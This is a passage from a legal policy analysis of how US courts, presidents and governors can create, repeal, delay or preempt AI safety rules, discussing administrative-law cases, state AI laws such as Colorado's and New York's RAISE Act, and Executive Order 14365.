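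But *Loper Bright* can also work against an administration that repeals rules. In 2025 President Trump told agencies that recent Supreme Court decisions let them "immediately repeal" certain rules without public comment, on the theory that the rules had always been unlawful. A judge owes that theory no deference either. If the agency has misread the statute, the repeal fails, even if the agency could have repealed the rule for policy reasons. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's discretionary decisions only on the reasons it gave when it made them.

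The "major questions" doctrine is a greater obstacle to new rules. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected an EPA plan to push power companies from coal towards gas, wind and solar. EPA relied on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the majority required clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of that size. It thought a rarely used phrase in an old statute was a poor basis for restructuring the electricity industry, particularly as Congress had repeatedly declined to do something similar.

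A binding frontier AI rule would share several of these features. The technology is economically and politically important, the statute would probably be decades old, and Congress has been debating bills that would create the power the agency claimed to have already. The agency could answer that testing a few models is a modest burden compared with the workplace vaccine-or-test rule the justices blocked in 2022, which covered 84 million workers. The justices have never set a threshold in dollars or people, so both sides could argue over whether the rule is big enough to block. A reporting duty looks much less likely to be blocked than a power to forbid a model's release.

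An agency might also present its rule as a national security measure. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The 2026 tariff case left open whether the doctrine applies to emergency statutes.

The doctrine rarely protects a safety rule from repeal, because an agency that repeals a rule usually claims no new power over anyone. Critics see this as a built-in bias against regulation. The doctrine's defenders answer that Congress, not an agency, should make the largest decisions, and that Congress can always pass a clearer law. That is a good answer in principle, but Congress has not yet passed such a law for frontier AI.

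A challenger can also attack the statute itself under the nondelegation doctrine, by arguing that Congress gave away its lawmaking power without enough guidance. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute on this ground since 1935. It declined to do so in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about charges on telecoms companies that pay for phone and internet services in places such as rural areas, schools and libraries. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to raise a "sufficient" amount. The challengers wanted a numerical limit, but Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a 6–3 majority, held that "sufficient" sets both a minimum and a maximum. Congress needs only to supply an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and some boundaries.

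Most plausible AI statutes would pass that test. An instruction to prevent "unreasonable risks" from AI models is vague, but no vaguer than many laws the courts have upheld. But three justices dissented, and challengers keep bringing suits. Dobkin and colleagues describe one by Texas trade groups, who argue that Congress violated the Constitution by giving the federal workplace safety agency so much discretion over its standards. A win for them could threaten every broad safety statute, including any that Congress might write for AI.

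### Did the agency give a good enough reason?

An agency with clear power to act can still lose in court if its decision is "arbitrary and capricious", the APA's phrase for a decision that the agency has not reasonably thought through or explained. The leading case is about the repeal of a car safety rule. In 1977 the Transportation Department ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seatbelts, which it expected to save about 12,000 lives a year. Under Reagan, the department's highway safety agency scrapped the requirement. It reasoned that carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars and that drivers could easily detach them, so the rule might save hardly anyone.

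In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the justices unanimously faulted that reasoning because the agency had not even discussed requiring airbags, which it could have done if the belts were useless. The Supreme Court also held that an agency must justify rescinding a rule and cannot treat a repeal as if it had never regulated. Judges look for mistakes such as an agency ignoring an important part of the problem, relying on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or contradicting the evidence. They do not ask whether they would have made the same choice.

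Justice William Rehnquist agreed with the majority about the airbags but not about the seat belts. He added that an election is "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. That remark is rightly popular with new administrations, but it only gives an agency a reason to reconsider a rule, and the agency must still carry out that review.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made policy changes easier for agencies to defend. The Federal Communications Commission had decided to punish broadcasters for isolated swear words that it used to tolerate. The justices held that an agency must acknowledge the change, show that the law permits the new policy and give good reasons for it, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old. The agency must explain more fully if it contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people depend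 heavily on the old policy.

People's reliance on an existing policy was central to *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The first Trump administration had ended a programme that gave work permits and protection from deportation to about 700,000 immigrants brought to the country as children, after the attorney general advised that it was unlawful. The Supreme Court accepted that his opinion bound the acting secretary of homeland security, but held that she still had choices. He had objected mainly to benefits such as work permits, so she should have considered ending those and keeping the protection from deportation. She had also failed to consider the people who had started degrees, careers and families in reliance on the programme. Her successor offered better reasons nine months later, but the justices refused to consider them because they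 came after the decision to end the programme.

This limits what a president can achieve through Executive Order 14215, which makes his and the attorney general's legal opinions binding on officials. If either concluded that an AI testing rule was partly unlawful, that would settle the legal question within the government. But the official responsible for the rule would still have to consider keeping the lawful part, and explain why if she dropped it too.

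Those relying on an AI safety rule could include hospitals that buy only tested models, insurers that set premiums using test results, and developers that have spent heavily on compliance and do not want to be undercut. An agency can override their interests if it considers them first.

### "The president told us to"

In late 2025, in a case about wind power, the government argued that an agency may skip these requirements by pointing to an order from the president. On his first day back in office, Trump had told agencies to stop approving wind projects until they finished a review. They complied, and seventeen states, the District of Columbia and a clean energy group sued. More than ten months after the order, the agencies still could not say when the review would end.

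In *State of New York v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), the government conceded that the agencies had considered only the president's instruction. The record consisted of his memorandum and one Interior Department order carrying it out. The government's lawyers argued that the agencies had "merely followed" the president and so had no decision to explain. Judge Patti Saris disagreed and set the suspension aside, Reuters (2025) reported on 8 December.

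Saris's main difficulty was a Supreme Court order from a month earlier. In *Trump v. Orr*, the justices had let the State Department require passports to show the holder's sex at birth, although the department had considered little besides an executive order. But the passport statute tells the department to follow rules that the president prescribes, and the Court's brief order stressed that Congress had "expressly required" this. No such statute covered wind permits, so Saris applied the normal test. She pointed out that the government had drawn the same distinction in its *Orr* brief, quoting Kagan's 2001 article.

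Several appeals courts have said much the same. The Ninth Circuit, for example, warned in 2024 that a president could otherwise protect any rule from review "with the single stroke of an executive pen". Government lawyers have a new argument since *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which Roberts wrote that executive officers exercise the president's power. It probably doesn't help them much, because *Slaughter* concerned who may fire the people running an agency, while the APA's test applies to what the agency does.

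So a president's instruction can explain why an agency reopened a question, and it can settle a choice of values that Congress left open, as in the stem cell case. But it is usually not enough by itself to justify the agency's answer. The exception in *Orr* could matter for AI, because Congress gave the Defense Production Act's powers to the president by name. A government lawyer defending the repeal of a reporting rule under that Act would certainly cite *Orr*, but the argument might fail because the Act has no sentence quite like the one in the passport statute.

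### Removing the "model cards" from health software

The federal health department recently repealed an AI disclosure rule through the ordinary rulemaking process. Its health technology office (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for patient records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. From January 2025, certified products that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 pieces of information about it. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), this "model card" covered who built and funded the tool, what data was used to train it, how well it worked and its known risks. Developers also had to manage those risks.

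The department proposed to remove these duties on 29 December 2025 and took comments for 60 days. It published the final rule on 28 October 2026, but the old requirements apply until the rule takes effect on 28 December. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that the rule removes the duty to supply the information, users' ability to view and change it, and the risk management requirement.

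TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the whole proposal, and they made a difference. ONC had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but ended up removing 14. It kept the privacy and security criteria that the American Hospital Association had defended. It did not keep the model cards, as the association had also asked, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on that question agreed with the hospitals. Agencies have to respond to comments, but they don't have to adopt the majority's view.

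ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) states that its changes "directly align with Administration goals" and cites Trump's ten-for-one order. Unlike the wind agencies, ONC also had other reasons. It found that clinicians rarely opened the model cards and that compliance discouraged investment, and it argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal nondiscrimination rule already covered algorithm safety. The department expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

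A hospital that sued would have some good arguments. Commenters had told the office that the main readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software, so evidence about busy clinicians is only partly relevant. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. The office could have required a shorter card written for those committees, and a judge might see that option as similar to the airbags.

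The rule would probably survive anyway. ONC acknowledged that transparency has value but decided that the cost was too high, which *Fox* allows. The duty had applied for less than two years, so few people can have relied on it as heavily as the immigrants in *Regents* relied on their program. Hospitals can also demand the same information in their contracts, though small ones may lack the bargaining power. The office has already begun its next rule and could return to AI oversight there, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

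The repeal took exactly a year from proposal to effective date. Commerce took about six months longer to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would.

### When an agency does nothing

An executive who dislikes an AI rule may choose never to finish it, and courts are least useful against this tactic. The APA lets a judge "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but the Supreme Court read this narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmentalists had complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land it was supposed to preserve. The justices unanimously held that a court can order only a specific action that the law requires the agency to take. The bureau had a general duty to protect the land, but it could decide how to do so.

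If the law does require a specific action, judges use the factors from *TRAC v. FCC* (D.C. Circuit, 1984) to decide whether a delay is unreasonable. They consider any timetable Congress set, whether the delay endangers people's health or only their money, how much it harms them, and what other work the agency would have to put off. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding bad faith. Even so, they are patient with agencies. In *TRAC*, the Federal Communications Commission had spent almost five years considering whether a phone company had overcharged its customers, and the court only ordered it to supply a schedule and report on its progress.

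Outsiders can also force an agency to answer by petitioning for a rule. If the agency refuses, a court can review the refusal, but very deferentially. The best-known successful challenge is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). EPA had refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, partly because it thought this might interfere with the president's climate diplomacy. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that the Clean Air Act required EPA to decide whether the gases endangered people, or explain why it could not. The Court also held that the Act did not allow EPA to refuse on the basis of the president's other priorities.

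After that victory, EPA did not make the finding until late 2009, under a different president. It proposed to withdraw the finding in 2025, so the victory's effect may not last.

The petitioners won because, under the Clean Air Act, EPA "shall" set standards once it finds a danger. The statutes now used for AI contain no such requirement. If a campaign group asked Commerce to revive the 2024 reporting proposal and Commerce replied that it had more urgent work, the group would almost certainly lose in court.

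### Who can sue

A developer subject to a new testing rule can easily show the concrete injury required for standing, because it must pay for the tests. Challengers generally have six years to sue, and the Supreme Court held in *Corner Post* (2024) that this period starts when the rule first injures them. A company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge an AI rule issued in 2027.

People whom a rule protects have a much harder time challenging a change to it in court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion sued after the FDA loosened its safety restrictions on the drug mifepristone. The justices ruled unanimously that the doctors could not sue, because they did not prescribe the drug and could not show that the change would injure them.

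An increased risk of harm is sometimes enough to let a group sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit heard the Natural Resources Defense Council's challenge to EPA's exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated that the exemptions raised each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer by about 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get skin cancer because of the exemptions, and the court allowed the suit.

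An AI safety group might try the same approach. If repealing a rule raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, each member would face a much larger risk than in the pesticide case. But skin cancers occur separately, so a large group could be fairly sure that some of its members would get one. A catastrophe would hit everyone at once or not at all, so there would be a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the repeal harmed no member that year, and a judge could easily call the injury speculative. Strangely, the law makes it easier to sue over a few likely cancers than over a small chance of mass death.

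The group would also need evidence for its figure, and the best source might be Commerce itself. If Commerce had justified the original rule by estimating how much it would reduce the risk, the group could cite that estimate.

Businesses and states are more promising challengers. In the wind case, Saris accepted evidence that suppliers had lost contracts and that states had lost tax revenue and access to cheaper power. A company that tests AI models could similarly show that it had lost work because of a repeal. It would then have to show that its interests fall within the "zone" that the statute protects. The D.C. Circuit turned away a group of waste treatment firms in 1988 because they wanted stricter rules mainly to get more business. The Supreme Court has since described the zone test as undemanding, so a testing company would have a better chance today.

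### What the winner gets

The APA directs courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Judges have long understood this to mean cancelling the rule for everyone, which lawyers call vacatur. Just Security's *Pathways to “universal” relief after Trump v. CASA* quotes the D.C. Circuit's view that vacatur is "the ordinary result". If the unlawful action was a repeal, the old rule normally comes back. A judge may instead leave a flawed rule in place while the agency corrects it, especially if the mistake looks easy to fix and cancelling the rule would cause serious disruption.

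An injunction, by contrast, orders officials not to do something. In *Trump v. CASA* (June 2025), a case about Trump's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the people suing need. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counts 34 nationwide injunctions in the five months before the ruling and 16 in the year after it. Trump was also signing fewer orders by then, so the ruling may not explain the whole drop.

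The justices said in a footnote that they were not deciding whether the APA allows vacatur. Crowell & Moring's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief* (2026) reports that lower courts have continued to set rules aside for everyone, and to suspend them for everyone while a case is pending. The Supreme Court may still end this practice. Justice Neil Gorsuch has doubted that "set aside" means blocking a rule for everyone, while Kavanaugh has defended the traditional view that it does.

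For most AI rules, *CASA* has changed little so far. The important exception is export controls, which are exempt from APA review, so a company challenging something like the Fable letter would probably have to ask for an injunction. If a small software firm won, the judge might restore the model only for that firm. The government could then choose not to appeal and avoid the risk of losing in a higher court.

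### One testing rule, challenged twice

Suppose a 1976 statute lets the Secretary of Commerce set "reasonable" standards for products that pose an "unreasonable risk of injury". In 2029 she uses it to require outside testing of the largest AI models before release. If the testers find a dangerous capability, the developer must fix the problem before releasing the model. The statute and the figures below are invented.

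A developer sues, and nobody disputes its standing because the tests cost it $40 million a year. It argues that Congress had products like lawnmowers in mind in 1976, that a model running on a remote server is not a "product", and that years of debate over frontier AI bills show that the secretary doesn't already have this power. The government replies that Congress chose broad words so that the law could cover new dangers.

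Under *Loper Bright*, the judge reads the statute without favouring either side. The nondelegation argument is weak after *Consumers' Research*. The ban on release is the part of the rule most open to challenge, because it gives one official a veto over the main products of some of the world's most valuable companies. A judge could well demand clearer authority for that. Testing alone looks more like an ordinary product standard. The judge strikes down the ban but upholds the testing requirement, because the secretary had explained that testing could work without the ban.

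Over the next two years, testers examine 30 models and find serious dangers in four. The developers fix all four before release, although the rule no longer requires it. A new president takes office and orders a repeal. His secretary proposes the repeal, takes comments for 30 days and publishes a final rule. The secretary gives two reasons in the rule: the president has decided that testing slows American companies, and the attorney general has advised that the 1976 statute never covered AI.

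The developer is delighted, so somebody else has to sue.

| Possible challenger | Injury it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety group | Greater risk to its members | A judge may think the risk speculative |
| Testing company | Lost contracts | It may want the rule only for the business |
| Hospital chain that relies on the test results | The cost of testing models itself | The government will say it chose to spend the money |
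| State government | Damage to its own systems from an untested model | It may have to wait for an incident, or show that one is likely |

The testing company is the safest plaintiff because it has lost $12 million in contracts. It also has a strong case on the merits. The judge has already held that the statute allows testing, and would probably reject the attorney general's contrary opinion. The secretary may consider the president's preference for speed, but hasn't discussed the four dangerous models or asked whether a faster test would meet the president's concern. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court faulted the highway agency for a similar failure to consider requiring airbags.

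If no court had ruled on the testing requirement in 2029, the attorney general's advice would help the government far more. The judge would have to decide for the first time whether the old statute covers AI models. If it doesn't, the testing rule was never lawful, and a court would be unlikely to revive it just because the secretary had explained the repeal badly.

If the testing company wins and the judge sets the repeal aside, all developers, including those that took no part in the case, must start testing again. The secretary can still repeal the rule if she supports the repeal with evidence. She might show that a government institute now runs equivalent tests at public expense, or that newer models have safeguards that regulators did not anticipate when they wrote the 2029 rule. Under *Fox* she doesn't have to prove that her policy is safer. A second attempt might take a year, and if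 she announces that she won't enforce the rule in the meantime, the testing company will need a new lawsuit, which *Heckler v. Chaney* would make harder to win.

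## What can governors and presidents do about state AI rules?

The Administrative Procedure Act covers only federal agencies, and the president can freeze, review or redirect only federal rules. State agencies, many of which answer to a governor, write rules under state statutes. This matters for AI because states have passed most of the binding AI-specific laws. President Trump has spent a year trying to override some of those laws without a new statute from Congress.

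### Governors and their agencies

A president chooses the head of every executive department, but most governors share power with other elected officials. Voters in 43 states elect the attorney general, who often enforces AI laws in court and may belong to a different party from the governor. A governor generally can't dismiss an elected attorney general or decide which companies the attorney general sues.

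States also differ on who checks draft rules. In California, a separate Office of Administrative Law reviews them. In Pennsylvania, a five-member commission does, and legislative leaders choose four of its members. Wisconsin's legislature gave the governor more power in 2011 by requiring agencies to get the governor's written approval before they start work on a rule and again before they finish it. In 2019, the state's supreme court held that the requirement applied even to the schools superintendent, whom voters elect separately.

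Florida Governor Rick Scott tried to control rulemaking without a statute like Wisconsin's. On his first day in office in January 2011, he ordered the agencies he controlled to suspend rulemaking until a new office on his staff had approved each proposal. He could only ask other agencies to do the same, as Radey Law Firm (2011) explains. The new office worked much like OIRA, but it could also stop agencies that ignored it. According to the Florida Supreme Court's *Whiley v. Scott* (2011), Scott ordered the secretary of state not to publish any rulemaking notice without the office's permission. A second order in April dropped the word "suspend" but kept the approval requirement.

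Rosalie Whiley challenged the orders as a citizen and taxpayer. She used *quo warranto*, an old procedure in which a court asks an official what authority he has for his actions. The Florida Supreme Court ruled 5–2 in her favor. Jax Daily Record's *Supreme Court invalidates part of Scott rulemaking order* (2011) reports the majority's view that rulemaking is a legislative power, which the legislature lends to agencies. The legislature had set out the steps for rulemaking in Florida's Administrative Procedure Act, and the governor could not add another.

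The two dissenters argued that the state constitution gives the governor "supreme executive power" and that he could fire these agency heads at will. The majority replied that the power to remove officials does not include the power to control their decisions. Strauss draws the same distinction in the debate about presidents.

Scott lost the case and called the ruling nonsensical, but the legislature gave him most of the control he wanted a year later. In 2012 it amended the Florida Act to say that nothing in the Act limits a governor's authority to direct appointees who serve at his pleasure. Under the amendment, an agency head who follows such directions has not given away her statutory power.

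*Whiley* does not bind courts elsewhere. In 1999 New York's highest court dismissed a challenge to a similar review office, which Governor George Pataki had created by executive order, because the challengers lacked standing. A governor has a much stronger legal position when relying on a clear statute than on the general executive power, but an order without a clear statute behind it may still remain in effect if nobody has standing to sue.

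### California's automated decision rules

Governor Gavin Newsom influenced an AI rule in 2025 by writing a letter. California's voters had created the state's privacy agency in 2020 and told it to regulate how businesses use automated decision-making technology. Newsom could not give orders to the five-member board that runs the agency. The governor appoints two members and can remove them, while the attorney general and legislative leaders choose the other three.

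In April 2025 Newsom wrote to the agency that its draft could have unintended consequences and impose large costs on the technology industry. He urged it not to go beyond what voters had asked for. The board then removed references to artificial intelligence, dropped a section on behavioural advertising, and limited the rules to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. The earlier draft could also have covered software that played a key part in a person's decision.

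It is hard to tell how much the letter mattered, because businesses and some legislators had already complained, and the board had asked its staff to narrow the draft earlier that month. But the board ended up close to what Newsom wanted, and he never had to use any legal power.

The board adopted the rules in July and sent them to the Office of Administrative Law. This office checks whether the agency had authority for a rule and whether the rule is necessary, clear, consistent with other law and free of duplication. It cannot reject a rule because it prefers a different policy, and it normally has 30 working days to decide. The governor appoints the office's director, and an agency can ask the governor to overturn a rejection. The office approved the rules in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, though businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements on automated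 decisions.

A governor can also speed up rules. Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, describes an order that Newsom signed in September 2026 to speed up two new laws on independent organisations that check AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the laws. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can revoke the order but must still carry out the laws.

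### New York's new AI office

Governor Kathy Hochul had the most influence over New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. The legislature passed it in June 2025. New York governors often agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in the next session, and Hochul did this in December. The amendments brought the Act closer to California's transparency law and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

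The amendments added a dedicated office for frontier developers to the state's Department of Financial Services; California's law has no equivalent. Large developers will have to file information with the office, which can issue rules to carry out the Act and must report every year on how it is working. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The governor nominates the superintendent who runs the department, and the state Senate confirms the choice. A governor who disliked the Act could pick someone who would write few rules or weak ones. But the duties in the statute would remain, and the separately elected attorney general can sue developers that break them. The office gives the governor much more control over the rules than California's privacy agency does, but no more control over court cases.

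### Colorado needed its legislature

Colorado Governor Jared Polis could not postpone the state's 2024 AI Act once he had signed it, and the legislature had given the rulemaking power to the elected attorney general, Phil Weiser. The Act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. Polis signed it in May 2024 despite having "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It was due to take effect in February 2026.

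So Polis had to persuade legislators. They failed to agree on amendments in the regular session of 2025, then moved the law's effective date to 30 June 2026 in a special session that August. Polis also set up a working group, which delivered a draft replacement in March 2026. By late April, nobody had introduced a bill based on the draft, and the session was due to end in mid-May (StateScoop, 2026).

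By then Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had sued to block the Act, and the Justice Department had joined the case. Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act against xAI for the time being (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The legislature then passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), companies will instead have to give notices and keep documentation when automated tools materially influence important decisions about consumers, and consumers will gain some rights. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027. The 2024 Act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

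Polis got a lighter law, but it took him two years. Weiser could give xAI temporary relief within weeks because he controlled enforcement.

### What a president can do about state law

A president has less power over Colorado's AI law than Governor Polis had. A president can't veto a state bill, dismiss a state regulator or tell a state agency what rules to write. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. A president's policy is not a law, so it can't preempt state law by itself.

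The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had found that the United States had violated a treaty by failing to tell arrested Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the convictions. Texas refused, and the justices held 6–3 that the president could not turn the treaty obligation into binding domestic law by himself.

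There is an exception in foreign affairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court held, 5–4, that agreements between the president and European governments overrode a California law on Holocaust-era insurance. A president who signed an international agreement on frontier AI might try the same argument against a state testing law. But no such agreement exists, and the Court read the exception narrowly in *Medellín*.

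Trump first asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he objected to "50 discordant" state standards and directed federal officials to act against them through lawsuits, grants and their agencies' own powers.

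| Instruction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general: create a task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January; no court ruling against a state AI law |
| Commerce: list "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No list seems to have appeared |
| Commerce: deny some broadband money to states with listed laws | 11 March 2026 | No guidance on AI laws seems to have appeared |
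| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | Not yet due |
| FTC: explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI outputs | 11 March 2026 | Proposed in July; not final |
| White House advisers: recommend a preemption law to Congress | None | Published on 20 March |

The order also lists subjects that the recommendation to Congress must leave to the states, including child safety and a state's own use of AI. The task force can sue over any state AI law that conflicts with the president's policy, including laws on those subjects.

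### The task force's first cases

The Justice Department entered its first case against a state AI law in April 2026, when it joined xAI's suit in Colorado. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the Colorado law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its chatbot, Grok, says. It also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, because the law covered any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident.

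The department argued instead that the Act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by pushing companies to treat people differently by race or sex. It objected in part to the Act's exemption for AI used to increase diversity. This argument doesn't depend on federal AI policy, so a court could have accepted it without deciding anything about Order 14365. The legislature replaced the Act before any judge ruled.

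In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case without joining it.

The order also directs the task force to argue that states are unlawfully regulating interstate commerce. That argument has been harder to make since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how companies behave elsewhere. A state AI law that favoured local developers would be much easier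 to challenge, but the frontier statutes apply to developers wherever they are based.

### When can a federal agency's rule override state law?

A federal agency can preempt state law with a binding rule, but the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that it can do so only where Congress has given it power over the subject.

If Congress or an authorized agency expressly displaces state law, courts mostly have to decide which state laws the wording covers. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of airlines, where Congress removed federal control of fares and also barred states from regulating them. Without an express provision, a challenger usually has to show that a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, or that the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. Federal law can also exclude states from an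 entire field, such as nuclear safety.

Two Supreme Court cases show the difference between a rule and an agency's opinion. After losing *State Farm*, the Transportation Department issued a new safety standard that deliberately let carmakers phase in a mix of airbags and automatic belts. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the justices held that a driver couldn't sue Honda under local law for leaving out an airbag, because the lawsuit would defeat the department's choice. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had written in the introduction to a rule that its approval of drug labels overrode state lawsuits. The justices gave this claim no weight, since the agency hadn't asked for comments on it.

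The FTC's document looks much more like the one in *Wyeth*. On 1 July 2026 its two remaining commissioners voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory that a company deceives users if it secretly steers an AI system's answers towards an ideological goal, because users expect the system to pursue the aims they give it. Under this theory, federal law against deception overrides a state's requirement to steer answers in that way. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI Act as an example of a law that would be "impliedly preempted".

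The theory is sound for a state law that forces companies to deceive their users, but such a law is hard to find. Arnold & Porter's lawyers point out that companies could comply with many state laws on transparency, risk or discrimination and still tell users truthfully what they had done. They also describe the commission's best reply, that states pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose properly. That argument might work against some discrimination laws, but it has little to do with a frontier AI statute that requires a developer to publish its safety plans and report accidents.

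Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, argues that the FTC would need a formal rule to preempt state AI laws. Congress requires extra steps for most FTC rules on unfair or deceptive practices, which makes the process slower than ordinary notice and comment. The digital rights group EFF (2026) also argues that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. The statement was still a proposal on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

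The FCC has an even weaker starting point. Before Trump signed the order, the FCC had asked whether it should eventually preempt state AI laws under its power to remove obstacles to telecoms networks. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, replied that the power had never covered "decisions made by software", according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). Trade groups answered that some state AI laws could affect how companies manage networks or detect fraud. That is a fair point about those laws, but it gives the commission no obvious power over a model developer's safety reports. *FCC Floats Rules To Preempt States On Wireline Approvals* (Cole, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the FCC proposed preempting unfair delays in approving cables.

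A president who wants neither federal nor state rules on frontier AI needs Congress, because agencies usually have to regulate something before they can override state rules on it. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that once the FCC had decided it lacked authority to regulate net neutrality, it could not stop states from writing their own net neutrality laws.

### Broadband money

The largest sum affected by the order comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion for high-speed internet. After the administration cut construction costs, about $21 billion remained. Under the order, a state with an "onerous" AI law would lose its share of the money not needed for construction, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

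The Supreme Court allows conditions on federal grants, within limits it set out in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). A condition must be clear, relate to the purpose of the grant, leave the state a real choice and not require the state to violate the Constitution. In *Dole*, Congress had withheld 5 per cent of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol.

Coercion would probably be the states' weakest argument. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a threat to withdraw all of a state's Medicaid funding, which made up more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget. Missouri, by comparison, had about $900 million of broadband money at risk, a single payment to a state that spends roughly $50 billion a year.

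States have a stronger argument that Congress never attached this condition. The 2021 statute is about broadband and does not mention AI laws. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Trump could not withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers, because only Congress could impose that condition. The government would answer that the broadband statute lets Commerce approve other uses of leftover money that serve the programme's goals. The order seems written to prepare for a dispute over relevance, because it requires Commerce to explain how differing AI laws threaten broadband networks. A court might accept that explanation for a law restricting AI in network management, but it would be less plausible for a law on reporting dangerous capabilities.

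House Democrats have called the plan an unlawful refusal to spend money Congress provided, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). But there is no specific decision to challenge yet. The Commerce Department's telecoms agency, NTIA, said in March that it would target only "a handful of states". In September it released some of the money for more construction and left the AI question for later guidance. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that on 30 September six senators from both parties were still asking for guidance on how states could use the rest.

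The threat has affected state politics anyway. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) describes Missouri legislators hesitating over a bill that would ensure a person or company was always liable for harm caused by AI. In Louisiana, legislators stopped work on four bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office told them the White House opposed the bills. An undefined threat may even deter states more effectively than a published list would, because a state on the list could sue and every other state would know it was safe.

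NTIA already uses a similar condition, though it at least concerns broadband, the service the government is paying for. States must promise not to enforce net neutrality or price laws against companies that take the grants. Advocacy groups urged California to refuse $1.4 billion because they feared for the state's regulations (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

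### One national rule or many state rules?

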